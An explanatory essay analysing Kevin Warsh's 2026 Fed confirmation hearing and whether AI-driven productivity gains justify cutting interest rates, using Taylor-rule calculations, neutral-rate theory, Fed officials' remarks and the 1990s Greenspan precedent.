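Most reports led with the 26 economists who expected almost no effect. Of the rest, 13 thought AI would noticeably raise inflation and six thought it would noticeably lower it, which is just as awkward for Warsh.

Press accounts of the neutral rate question are less complete. The *Financial Times* report, as quoted in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*, gave one figure for both questions, "almost 60 per cent". Asia Business Daily reported that 56% expected little effect on interest rates. This probably refers to the neutral rate question, where 25 of 44 answers would be just under 57%. About a third thought AI would raise the neutral rate slightly, according to MEXC's *60% of economists doubt AI will allow the Fed to cut* (2026).

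The headline Van Hollen cited went somewhat further than the two questions, neither of which mentioned rate cuts or potential output. The answers on inflation are also hard to interpret, because a forecast of inflation depends on what the forecaster assumes the Fed will do. An economist who expected AI to lower inflation, and the Fed to offset this by cutting rates, could have answered "no effect". The neutral rate question avoids this problem, and most of the panel saw little change there too.

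More than three quarters of the panel also wanted the Fed's holdings below $6 trillion within two years, MEXC reported, so most shared the aim in Warsh's reply of shrinking the balance sheet. But the holdings then stood at $6.6 trillion, and reducing them by about a tenth to reach $6 trillion would not obviously offset a rate cut of two and a half points.

By June the panel had moved further away from expecting rate cuts, for a reason unrelated to AI. The Financial Times' *Economists bet on higher rates as Kevin Warsh takes reins* reports that a small majority of 47 economists expected the Fed to raise rates by at least a quarter point before the end of the year, whereas more than 60% had expected lower rates in early March. It attributes the change to fuel costs.

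### What a policy rate of 1% would require

A Taylor rule gives a rough idea of how large AI's effects would have to be. The economist John Taylor proposed the original in 1993 as a summary of how the Fed had been setting rates:

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first two terms add up to a neutral policy rate. The third raises the rate when inflation is above 2%, and the fourth lowers it when the economy is producing less than it could. Advocates of lower rates use such rules too. Miran (2025) called them "a useful tool" in *Nonmonetary Forces and Appropriate Monetary Policy* and used them to argue that the Fed's policy was too tight.

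With r* at 1%, inflation at 3% and no output gap, roughly the conditions of April 2026, the rule gives 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5%. If AI lowered both inflation and r* by 0.2 points, the most that the majority in the poll expected, the rule would give 0.8 + 2.8 + 0.4 = 4.0%. That half-point cut would be worthwhile, but it is only a fifth of the one Van Hollen asked about.

Warsh's argument at the hearing was about potential output, which enters through the gap. If nothing else changes, the gap has to satisfy

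4.5 + 0.5 × output gap = 1,

so it has to be −7%. The economy would have to be able to produce 7% more than people were buying. A deep recession can open a gap like that by cutting spending, but Van Hollen had excluded a recession. AI would have to do it by raising potential output 7% further than spending. Over the 20 months that Warsh's lags allow, that is an extra 4.2% a year. Goldman Sachs's projection of 1.5 points a year, the highest of the estimates that Kedia collected, would take nearly five years to get there, even if spending did not respond at all.

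The result depends heavily on the weight given to the gap, and another common version of the rule doubles it to 1.

| Case | r* | Inflation | Output gap | Rate with gap weight 0.5 | Rate with gap weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly April 2026 | 1% | 3% | 0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| AI lowers r* and inflation by 0.2 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Inflation at target | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
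| Inflation at target, potential 2% ahead | 1% | 2% | −2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Potential 7% ahead, inflation unchanged | 1% | 3% | −7% | 1.0% | −2.5% |

With the larger weight on the output gap, the rule gives a rate of 1% if the gap is −3.5% and inflation is still 3%, or if the gap is −2% and inflation has fallen to target. To reach −2% in 20 months, potential output would have to outgrow spending by 1.2 points a year, which is within the range of published estimates of AI's effect. The rule therefore allows a rate of 1%, but only if the optimistic estimates come true almost at once, spending does not respond, the neutral rate does not rise, and inflation falls by a full point.

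A Taylor rule is crude because it uses current inflation and the current gap, although policy takes months to work. It also ignores the balance sheet, so it can't settle Warsh's point about that second tool. In April 2026 its level was off. The rule gave a rate of 4.5% when the actual range was 3.5 to 3.75%, yet nobody on the FOMC had voted for an increase at the March meeting. The rule is probably more useful for estimating changes in the rate than its level, and cutting the actual rate by half a point would have left it at about 3.1%.

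The rule's result also depends on the inputs. Warsh told Cortez Masto a few minutes later that he was most interested in underlying inflation, which leaves out one-time price changes. If that were 2.3%, the rule would give 3.45%, very close to the actual rate. An r* of 1%, however, favors his case for lower rates. Citadel Securities' *Some Macro Thoughts AI Will Displace…The Fed's View of Neutral* compared models used within the Fed and found estimates of r* from about 1.1% to 2.1%. At 2.1%, with inflation at 3%, the rule gives 5.6%.

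### Why faster growth may raise the neutral rate

Most of the table keeps r* at 1% while AI transforms the economy, which is convenient for anyone who wants a cut. Standard theory predicts that a lasting rise in productivity growth will push r* up. The textbook formula is

r* = ρ + γg

where g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ (rho) measures impatience, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

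A household can spend a dollar today or save it and spend a dollar plus interest next year. It wants compensation of ρ for waiting. If it also expects to be richer next year, an extra dollar will mean less to it then, so it wants a further γ times g. At any lower interest rate, households would all try to borrow against their higher future income, and too few would save. The rate has to rise until saving and borrowing balance.

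If ρ is 0.5%, γ is 1 and g is 1.5%, then r* is 2%. If AI raises growth to 2.5%, r* rises to 3%, and the neutral policy rate, with inflation at 2%, rises from 4% to 5%. With γ at 2, the same increase in growth raises r* by two points. The formula tends to produce levels above most estimates of r*, which suggests it leaves something out, and economists use it mainly to predict the direction in which r* will move.

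Firms also push interest rates up when they borrow to invest. Citadel Securities put AI investment at about $650 billion for 2026. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found in August that the surge in data centers was raising interest rates, but that lower investment in housing was offsetting the effect for now.

The effect of higher productivity on interest rates depends heavily on whether the improvement lasts. Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, described the textbook model in a May speech in Iceland, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026). In that model, a temporary jump in productivity leads people to expect lower productivity later, so they save for it, r* falls, and the central bank cuts its rate. If productivity growth itself rises and stays high, people expect to keep getting richer,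 so they spend and borrow more now, r* rises, and the central bank raises its rate.

The model's case for a cut is stronger when the AI boom is more modest, which is awkward for Warsh because he had called this one the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes and thought it could prove "structurally disinflationary". Musalem thought the recovery in productivity up to that point was less likely to be very persistent, because automation and investment had driven it. That would favor lower rates, but not for the reason Warsh gave.

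Forecasts have moved in the direction the formula predicts. Forecasters' median estimate of productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026). The neutral rate (r*) implied by their forecasts rose from about 1.0% to 1.7%, while their long-run inflation expectations barely moved. A higher neutral rate without lower expected inflation weakens the case for rate cuts. If productivity were the only cause of the rise in r*, the figures would imply a γ of about 1.4, but it probably isn't. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a model by the economist Rachel in which slower productivity growth helped to lower r* after 1990, and in which an AI productivity boom or a worldwide surge in government debt could now raise it. The surge in debt would raise r* even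 without an AI boom.

### The case for a lower neutral rate

The best argument on the other side is that AI could lower r* by replacing workers and so shifting a share of income from wages to the owners of capital. The formula leaves this out because it treats everyone as one household that grows steadily richer. Owners are richer on average and save more of each additional dollar, so total saving would rise, more money would be available to lend, and r* would fall. Musalem acknowledged this possibility in a note to his speech and said that it would put downward pressure on the policy rate.

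The productivity statistics give the premise some support. Unit labor costs rose 1.4% and output prices rose 5.0% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so labor's share fell by about 3.4%, or nearly two percentage points of business income. If owners save 35 cents more than workers out of an extra dollar (an illustrative assumption), a two-point shift raises saving by 0.7% of business income. AI investment of $650 billion is roughly 2% of American GDP. The comparison is loose because not all of that investment is additional or spent in the United States, but it suggests that the demand for funds has grown more than the supply.

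People who fear that AI may take their jobs could also save more, even if they expect the country to get richer. The bond manager PIMCO argued in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that such precautionary saving and a greater demand for safe assets could lower neutral rates over the medium term, even as AI raised long-run growth.

Job losses from AI could separately justify lower rates through their effect on the output gap. Jefferson observed in *AI and the economy* in November 2025 that these losses can create economic slack, at least until AI creates new jobs. The Fed ordinarily responds to slack by cutting rates. But Fed Governor Lisa Cook warned that unemployment might rise in a productivity boom without any increase in slack, according to Newsquawk's *Fed's Cook (voter) says neutral rate could fall over time*. If jobs disappear because employers no longer need that kind of work,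 lower rates may not bring them back.

Warsh's critics disagree about whether he holds the labor share argument. According to MacroMicro's summary of a note by the market strategist Ed Yardeni, Yardeni sees it as the foundation of Warsh's case and thinks it is wrong because the productivity boom is raising the neutral rate. The Roosevelt Institute's *What Kevin Warsh Should Consider If He Wants to Lower Interest Rates* recommended that he argue for a falling neutral rate instead, as a framework that would be more defensible than his own and win him more votes on the FOMC. The Roosevelt Institute's reading fits his public remarks better. He was promising large gains in take-home pay, not promoting a shift of income from labor to capital, although workers could still get those gains with a shrinking share of a fast-growing total.

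Even if the argument is right, it would not have answered Van Hollen's doubt. With inflation at 3% and no output gap, the Taylor rule gives a rate of 1% only if r* is −2.5%. The effects on income and saving build up only as firms replace workers, but firms are already borrowing for data centers. A neutral rate that rises now and falls in the 2030s would not justify a rate of 1% by December.

### What Fed officials said in 2026

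Warsh's future colleagues had begun to make the neutral rate argument in public well before the hearing. On 6 February Jefferson said that persistent increases in productivity growth would, other things being equal, tend to raise the neutral rate. Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) reported his remarks alongside those of Michael Barr, who did not expect the AI boom to be a reason for rate cuts. Neel Kashkari, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, suggested on 19 February that AI investment might already be driving the neutral rate up, while any boost to productivity could take five to ten years, according to a table of officials' remarks compiled by Yardeni Research (2026). By the end of that month, Yung's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates* described a potential rift at the Fed if Warsh kept pressing his view.

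Cook's position was the most favorable to lower rates among these officials, but it was conditional. She thought the surge in AI investment might have raised the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level. She said it could fall again once the productivity gains had arrived more fully, or if upheaval in the job market increased inequality.

Even Miran, the most determined advocate of cuts, said in October 2025 that AI investment could raise the neutral rate, according to notes by investingLive. He thought the rate had fallen for other reasons, including changes in immigration policy. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, nevertheless listed him with Warsh and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who used an AI productivity boom to argue for much lower rates.

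In a May speech, Musalem came closest to replying directly to the claim Van Hollen had attacked. He called himself an optimist about AI, but his staff put the chance that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth at only 25%. He considered it risky to rely on future productivity to solve current inflation. He also reexamined the 1990s, the precedent Warsh liked to cite. Greenspan's Fed held off on raising rates, but it kept the policy rate above 5% while core inflation fell from about 3% toward 2%. Adjusted for inflation, the rate was above 3%, far higher than in 2026. That Fed cut rates in 1998 because of a financial crisis that had begun in Asia.

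Jefferson returned to the subject twice in November, when the policy rate was a quarter point higher than at the hearing. Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, reported that he told a Brazilian central bank conference on 19 November that the AI build-out was currently adding to demand and inflation. Jefferson said productivity gains could hold prices down only "in the future", and gave no date.

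Six days earlier, in San Diego, he had said that AI could increase the economy's productive capacity "substantially but gradually", according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). He also said that in the last comparable boom, in the late 1990s, investment in computers, software and communications equipment added about three quarters of a point a year to productivity growth, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Jefferson Says Inflation Path Will Carry More Weight in Policy* (2026). If AI added as much, and spending did not respond at all, potential output would take more than nine years to get 7% ahead.

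## Blunt Rochester's question about gains that fail to arrive

Lisa Blunt Rochester, who once ran Delaware's labor department, asked Warsh what the Fed would do if it counted on AI's productivity gains and they never came. She spoke almost an hour after Kennedy, at 2:08:09 in Rev's transcript. She began with the Fed's independence and had Warsh confirm that the "regime change" he wanted meant changing policy, not removing the presidents of the regional Fed banks.

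She then repeated Warsh's phrases about AI, ending with his remark that central bankers have to make a bet. "I'm in the camp with Senator Kennedy," she said, but while Kennedy distrusted the people promoting AI, she objected to betting on something the Fed did not yet have the data to understand. She said Warsh and Powell had both acknowledged that lack of data.

Blunt Rochester asked what would happen to policy "if that surge doesn't materialize as expected". Warsh said the Fed needed better data and had to study more closely what the new investment could do for productivity. He said he didn't claim perfect knowledge, "but I do have an intuition." She then asked how much of his view on interest rates depended on the gains "showing up quickly".

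Warsh replied that AI had two effects. He guessed that building data centers would increase demand by "a few tenths of 1%". AI could also raise potential output, and that effect "could be considerably bigger", but he added, "We don't know that. We can't bank on that". He said the Fed still has to make informed judgments because monetary policy works with a lag, and if one is wrong, "you've got to call the flag on yourself".

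Warsh never answered Blunt Rochester's question about how soon the gains needed to arrive. He instead compared how large the two effects might be. The remark about the flag partly answers her earlier question, since it means the Fed would admit its mistake and reverse course. But he didn't say what evidence would convince him he was wrong, or how long he would wait for it.

Blunt Rochester didn't press Warsh. She closed by warning against using AI as "an excuse for making good policy", according to the transcript, though she presumably meant an excuse for not making it. Her office's press release, *Senator Blunt Rochester Pushes Fed Chair Nominee Kevin Warsh* (2026), drops the word "good" and omits both her question about speed and Warsh's reply.

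News reports of that reply contradict one another. Semafor reported that Warsh "doubled down" but left out his caveat. In the full reply, he described a possibility and told the Fed not to count on it, which is a retreat from his earlier remark that policymakers were "going to have to make a bet". Asianet Newsable overstated his caution, reporting that he wanted the Fed to get better data first and to resist policy bets. He did ask for better data, but it was the senator who warned against a bet. MeriTalk quoted him as saying "we don't have a long time to do new studies" about AI's effects, but in the transcript he said this to Hagerty about reforming the Fed.

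In his reply, Warsh still expected large gains and still held that the Fed must act before the data are clear, but he conceded that the gains were not certain. That makes Blunt Rochester's question harder to avoid, because the Fed has to decide how much to risk on gains that even Warsh would not count on.

### Cutting early or waiting

The Fed can cut rates early because it expects a surge in productivity, or it can wait for evidence. Either way, the surge may or may not come.

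| Fed's choice | Surge | Likely result | How easily the Fed can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts early | Comes | More output and jobs, with inflation near target if supply grows soon enough | Little to correct, unless cheap credit has fed a bubble |
| Cuts early | Does not come | Higher inflation | Slowly and at a high cost |
| Waits | Comes | Some lost output and jobs | Fairly easily, by cutting later |
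| Waits | Does not come | No extra inflation from a mistaken cut | Nothing to correct |

Cutting early without a productivity surge is probably the most damaging mistake. Suppose the policy rate is 3.6% and inflation is 3%, so the rate after inflation is 0.6%. The Fed cuts to 2.6%, the surge doesn't come, and inflation rises to 4%. The rate after inflation is now −1.4%. To return it to 0.6%, the Fed has to raise the policy rate to 4.6%, a two-point increase after a one-point cut. Warsh had made the general point to Scott, saying that once inflation takes hold, it is "more expensive and harder to bring it down".

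The lags Warsh described would make such a mistake harder to correct. If a rate change takes six to twelve months to reach the economy, a mistaken cut would have no visible effect for at least six months. Even if the Fed reversed the cut as soon as the effects appeared, the reversal would take another six to twelve months to work. The mistake could affect the economy for up to two years after the original decision, or longer if the Fed debated the data first.

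Some borrowers would also feel the correction more than others. Marketplace's *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem* (2026) reports that former Fed governor Randy Kroszner doubted an extra half percentage point on interest rates would slow AI investment much. If he is right, most of the slowdown in spending would have to come from home buyers and ordinary businesses, the "Main Street" Blunt Rochester said she was worried about.

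Waiting would also do harm if AI raises potential output by 1% and the Fed keeps spending from rising to match. The country would forgo roughly $320 billion of output a year, and by a common rule of thumb, unemployment would be about half a point higher than necessary. Some people who lose a job in such a period never fully recover their earnings. But the Fed would see inflation falling and could cut rates, and with its policy rate above 3.5% in April 2026, it had plenty of room.

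A simple calculation shows how confident the Fed would have to be. Let p be the probability of a surge, W the cost of having waited if it comes, and E the cost of having cut early if it doesn't. Cutting early has the lower expected cost only if

p × W > (1 − p) × E.

In May, Musalem's staff estimated a 25% chance of a surge. At those odds, cutting early is the better choice only if waiting by mistake would do more than three times as much harm as cutting by mistake. For someone 75% sure of a surge, waiting by mistake would need to do only more than a third as much harm. Much of the disagreement between Warsh and his critics could therefore be about the odds, and "we can't bank on that" doesn't sound like something a person who was 75% sure would say.

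An early rate cut may be the wrong choice even if the productivity surge comes. Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, argued in May that the right policy depends on whether people expect the surge, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). If the surge surprises people, supply grows before they spend the gains, and the Fed has room to lower rates. If everyone expects it, they start spending early, and the Fed should watch for inflation. Axios thought 2026 looked more like the second case, because business leaders already assumed an AI surge was coming.

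The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* also raises the risk, both in the 1990s and now, of being right about productivity but wrong about financial stability. In the early 2000s, productivity growth was high and inflation was low, and the Fed kept interest rates low. Yung points out that this contributed to a rapid rise in house prices and a huge credit bubble.

A productivity surge that fails to arrive could even call for lower rates. In November, Warsh warned that share prices could fall and unemployment rise if returns on AI investment disappointed, Rugaber reported. The answer to Blunt Rochester's question therefore depends at least partly on whether companies keep building data centers when the gains don't arrive. The Fed probably has to raise rates if they do, but it may have to cut them if the missing gains lead companies to stop building. Warsh mentioned neither possibility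 in his reply to her.

Events in 2026 provide a partial test. By the lags Warsh gave, a rate cut on the day of the hearing would have reached the economy between October 2026 and April 2027. *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026) reported an estimate by the former Fed economist Riccardo Trezzi that consumer prices were 4% higher in October than a year earlier. The war with Iran had pushed up gasoline prices, so the figure doesn't show that the productivity surge had failed to arrive. But with inflation that high, it was a bad time for a rate cut to start adding demand.

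### What Greenspan did in the 1990s

Warsh's best precedent for acting before the data are clear is Alan Greenspan's decision not to raise rates in September 1996. Unemployment was falling and wages were rising faster, and a substantial minority of the FOMC wanted to raise rates, but inflation was not rising. Greenspan told the committee that this combination made sense "only if productivity is indeed rising a lot faster than our statistics indicate" (Wolman 2026, *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*).

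Greenspan backed his intuition by having his staff go through decades of productivity figures, according to Wiseman (2026) in *'90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*. In the official numbers, service businesses from shops to law firms had become less productive over the years, despite heavy competition and large investments in technology. He didn't believe those numbers. He also thought workers were holding back on wage demands because they feared losing their jobs to automation, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

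He was right about the statistics. The first estimates showed annual productivity growth slowing from 3.4% in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later. The revised figures showed it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%, but a central banker would have had to wait about three years for accurate numbers. FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares three estimates of average growth from 1989 to 1995: 0.89% as of September 1996, 1.40% as of February 2000 and 1.51% as of June 2026. Part of the upward revision came from a 1999 decision to count software as investment.

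The committee agreed to leave rates unchanged. Fortune (2026) noted in June that this was risky because it went against the Phillips curve, the idea that low unemployment pushes inflation up. The decision turned out well, as the economy grew by more than 4% every year from 1997 to 2000 and consumer price inflation stayed below 2% for 17 months in a row.

But Greenspan's Fed never cut rates because productivity was growing faster.

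| Date | Policy rate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | Held at 5.25% | Greenspan's view of productivity |
| March 1997 | Raised to 5.5% | Strong demand and the risk of inflation |
| Late 1998 | Cut to 4.75% | Russia's default and the collapse of a large hedge fund |
| June 1999 to mid-2000 | Raised to 6.5% | Demand growing faster than productivity |

Holding a rate steady while inflation falls tightens policy, because the real rate (the rate minus inflation) rises. If the rate is 5.25% and inflation falls from 3% to 2%, the real rate rises from 2.25% to 3.25%. Greenspan avoided tightening further, whereas a cut in 2026 would have loosened policy. His bet was also easy to abandon. When the FOMC raised the rate by a quarter point six months later, it had no productivity-based cut to reverse.

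Al Broaddus, the president of the Richmond Fed, argued from 1997 that faster productivity growth called for higher rates because it raises the neutral rate. He dissented twice that year in favor of tighter policy. The inflation he predicted did not come, as he acknowledged in May 1998. A year later Greenspan conceded that those who favored leaning toward higher rates had "the arguments strongly on your side", and the Fed began raising rates that June. Broaddus had been right about the direction of rates but roughly two years early. This supports Greenspan's patience in 1996, but it also means that rates eventually rose even though the boom was real.

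The economist Dario Perkins complained that Warsh and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discuss only the Greenspan of 1995 and 1996 and "overlook the hawkish 1999/2000 variant", Wiseman reported. Goolsbee told reporters in February that the 1990s debate was about whether to delay interest rate increases, never about whether to cut rates.

Conditions in 2026 were also less favorable than in the late 1990s, when the federal government moved into surplus, trade barriers were falling and immigration was rising. In 2026 the government was running large deficits, and Trump had raised tariffs and restricted immigration. Yung adds that inflation was below 2% in the 1990s, which was true only later in the decade. Consumer price inflation was about 3% in 1996, close to the rate when Warsh testified. As Musalem had pointed out, the policy rate after inflation was much higher in the 1990s, but most estimates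 of the neutral rate are lower now, so part of that difference doesn't reflect looser policy.

The most important difference is that Greenspan inferred hidden productivity gains from prices that rose less than wages seemed to imply, while in 2026 prices were rising much faster than labor costs. Hidden productivity gains can't explain that gap. They would mean that labor costs were growing even more slowly than the statistics showed, which would make the gap wider.

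### Demand arrives first

Warsh may be right that AI will affect supply much more than demand, but an interest rate decision also depends on which effect comes first. For example, the AI build-out could add 0.3% to spending from the first year, while AI raises potential output slowly.

| Year | Added to spending | Added to potential output | Effect on output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | +0.2 points |
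| 2 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.6% | −0.3 points |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.0% | −0.7 points |

By the fourth year, the effect on supply is more than three times as large as the effect on demand. But in the first year AI pushes inflation up, and a rate cut made at the start would take effect during that year or soon after. The example favors Warsh, since it assumes that people don't spend more as they become richer.

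Goolsbee already saw signs of pressure on demand in February. He said that data centers had caused a shortage of heating and cooling technicians in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and that competition for land was raising the price of farmland. In October Warsh, by then the Fed's chair, told a conference in Bangkok that AI spending was "obviously hitting the demand side of the economy" before the supply side, and that central bankers had to recognize it as a "shock", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). He had mentioned both effects to Blunt Rochester, but he hadn't told her which would come first, and that would have answered much of her question.

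His guess of "a few tenths of 1%" is reasonable for the building work alone. Growth depends on how much AI investment increases from one year to the next. If it was $400 billion the year before it reached $650 billion, the increase would be about 0.8% of GDP. If half of that increase was spent on imported equipment, demand for American output would rise by about 0.4%.

Senator Warnock's office cited a Bloomberg analysis with a far higher estimate of AI spending, about 8% of GDP, which presumably includes much more than the $650 billion does. If spending had risen from 6% to 8% of GDP within a year, it would have added two percentage points to demand before subtracting imports, several times Warsh's guess.

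The guess also leaves out spending by people who feel richer because their shares have gone up. Kroszner told Marketplace that AI was making many people very wealthy and that they might be more likely to buy houses and spend. Rugaber reported that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, mostly because of consumer spending. Nobody can say how much of that spending came from gains in AI stocks, but a few tenths of 1% probably understates AI's total effect on demand.

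### Chips, electronics and electricity

A small addition to total demand can raise some prices a lot if it falls on goods that producers can't quickly make more of. For example, the high-bandwidth memory that AI companies buy takes up a large share of the memory industry's silicon wafers, and much of that capacity would normally go to chips for personal devices. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, reported that prices of computers and related equipment had risen 9.7% in a year. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, according to Rugaber, and several Fed officials were also worried about AI's demand for electricity and copper.

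Electricity prices rose 0.9% in October alone, compared with 0.4% for consumer prices overall, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026). Data centers are only one reason, along with fuel costs and grid spending, and a single month is a short period to judge by. The 2025 government shutdown stopped price collection that October, so most year-over-year comparisons are unavailable.

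These increases explain only a little of the overall inflation rate. If computers make up 0.5% of what households buy, a 9.7% rise adds about 0.05 points to annual inflation. If electricity makes up 2.5%, its rise in October added about 0.02 points to that month's 0.4%. Businesses also buy computers and electricity and may pass on the cost, so the full effect is larger. Still, AI can't be the main reason inflation was almost two points above target in the autumn. By late 2026, AI was raising some of these prices, but nobody could yet point to a general fall in prices that it had caused. Anna Paulson, the president of the Philadelphia Fed, said that AI's impact on productivity was unclear but "its effect on prices is not".

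Warsh could reply that he doesn't count every price increase as inflation. When Senator Tina Smith, a Minnesota Democrat, asked him about gasoline, he said prices change all the time in a market economy and that when inflation moves up, the Fed "had something to do with it". He told Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, that the Fed should focus on changes that persist and spread to prices in general.

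Economists routinely distinguish a one-time increase in the price level from continuing inflation. If inflation is 2% and a chip shortage raises the price level by an extra 1% this year, inflation is about 3% for a year and then returns to 2%, even if chips never get cheaper. If the shortage worsens by the same amount each year, inflation stays at about 3% until the worsening stops. Raising rates to fight a one-time increase would mostly reduce output after the increase was over.

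The shortage of memory chips could well be temporary. Micron and SK hynix have new factories due in 2027 and 2028, and Levin thought prices could cool sooner if AI companies slowed their spending. Gregory Daco, the chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, expected AI to keep adding to inflation for 12 to 24 months, which is a long time for a one-time price change. Ken Kuttner, a former Fed economist, told Marketplace that the decision would be much easier if inflation weren't already well above target. After more than five years of high inflation, people may treat another temporary increase as permanent and ask for higher pay or set higher prices. Trezzi already saw inflation as persistent and "a little bit everywhere".

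Warsh's distinction also weakens his case. If AI raises productivity only once, it lowers the price level once, and inflation then returns to where it was. A Fed that ignores a one-time increase in the price of computers should also ignore a one-time fall in the price of office work. AI would be "structurally disinflationary" only if it made productivity grow faster year after year.

### Cortez Masto and the wait for results

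Earlier in the hearing, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, had asked Warsh whether he agreed with some Fed officials who blamed tariffs for above-target inflation (1:12:22). He didn't, and turned to the quality of the data. He called the usual core measure a "rough swag" and said he preferred trimmed averages, which leave out the most extreme price changes wherever they occur.

Suppose ten equally important prices change by −6%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 26%. The ordinary average is 4%, but a trimmed average that drops the largest fall and the largest rise is 2.5%. A trimmed average would leave out much of a sudden jump in gasoline or computer prices but would rise if the increase spread to most other goods, so it is useful for judging whether the AI build-out is causing lasting inflation. It would also leave out the steepest price cuts from AI, which makes it an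 even-handed measure of Warsh's theory.

Warsh also wanted the Fed to survey a billion prices. He said inflation would be the change in the middle one, the "500 million and one price". Taken literally, the method counts the price of a paper clip as much as a month's rent, so the survey would have to weight prices by how much people spend on them.

Better price data would help, but Blunt Rochester asked about uncertainty over productivity. The experience of 1996 strongly supports improving productivity data, but it gives little reason to expect better data in time. Greenspan's staff found the official numbers implausible, but correcting them took years. Revisions can also raise or lower the estimates, so better data may show smaller gains than Warsh expects.

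Cortez Masto told Warsh she hoped he was right, but that people were suffering from high costs and she didn't know how long it would take for his theory "to gain traction or to be proven". She meant his whole approach to inflation, including his AI argument. Then she asked why anyone should trust him, since in 2007 he had said he saw no immediate systemic risk among the big banks. Warsh replied that he had warned for years about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, and that subprime mortgages were only one of many mispriced assets. Scott cut him off before he could give another example.

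The answer matters for what Warsh later promised Blunt Rochester, because a central banker who relies on correcting his own mistakes has to be willing to recognize them. Warren had said earlier that Warsh told her he had no regrets about his time as a governor, and when Cortez Masto raised this, he didn't name any. Wiseman notes that Warsh had also been wrong in the opposite direction after the recession, when he warned that inflation would soon accelerate.

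Warsh also did not say how long households would have to wait. He told Kim that prices had risen 25 to 35% since early 2020, and lower inflation would not reverse that. A family whose costs have risen 30% and whose pay has risen 25% needs its pay to outgrow prices by 4% before it can buy what it could in 2020. If AI raises real pay by 1% a year and nothing else changes, the family catches up about four years after the gains begin. If the gains take five years to begin, the low end of Kashkari's range, it catches up in about nine years.

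## Scott's and Moreno's concerns about jobs

Tim Scott was the first senator to bring up AI at the hearing. About 28 minutes into Rev's transcript, while listing subjects he didn't have time to cover, he said that AI would have a massive effect on the Fed's duty to maximize employment and that "our production may go up while our employment stays flat." He then used his own questions to ask about affordability and the Fed's independence.

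When output per hour grows as fast as output, employers need no extra hours, so employment stays flat. The third quarter of 2026 fit his description almost exactly, since output grew quickly and hours did not grow. Whether that is bad news depends on how many people are looking for work.

Warsh raised the same issue about 50 minutes later without being asked. He told Bill Hagerty that AI could ease inflation over time, but that there was "a question about what that means for employment", the other half of the Fed's mandate. He did not elaborate.

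### Almost no job growth, yet close to full employment

Tina Smith thought the job market already looked weak. Trump had called the economy "roaring like never before", but she pointed out that there had been almost no job growth in 2025. Warsh replied that the economy was "running about close to full employment", though he added that nobody ever knows the right number. He said the Fed has met its goal if Americans who want a job can find one.

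Smith and Warsh could both be right. If unemployment is 4% and the labor force grows by 1.5 million people a year, the economy has to add about 1.44 million jobs a year to keep the unemployment rate steady. If the labor force stops growing, the economy doesn't have to add any. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, reported in March that the working-age population had stopped growing and that immigration had kept the supply of labor rising only through 2024. His slides, *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness* (Levanon, 2026), listed weak job growth next to an unemployment rate that was "not high" and gave immigration policy a major role.

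Bernie Moreno raised immigration right after his question about AI. He suggested that letting in millions of people illegally made maximum employment harder to achieve. Warsh wouldn't comment on the policy and said the central bank takes the labor market as it is. But the Fed can't interpret a weak payroll figure without some estimate of how many workers have arrived or left.

Warsh's definition of full employment also doesn't account for mismatches between workers and the available jobs. Levanon noted that unemployment was high among young college graduates while employers were short of blue-collar workers. An economy can have enough jobs overall but too few of the kind a particular group trained for. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café also counts as employed.

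Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, came closest to asking Warsh how much he cared about this. At 1:40:15 he said Warsh's testimony hadn't really discussed employment, and that "if you don't have a job, you're in trouble." Warsh had mentioned full employment once in his spoken opening statement, as part of the Fed's mission. Warnock asked whether he considered the employment mandate as important as price stability, and whether weak job growth worried him. Scott ruled that Warnock was out of time and that Warsh should answer in writing.

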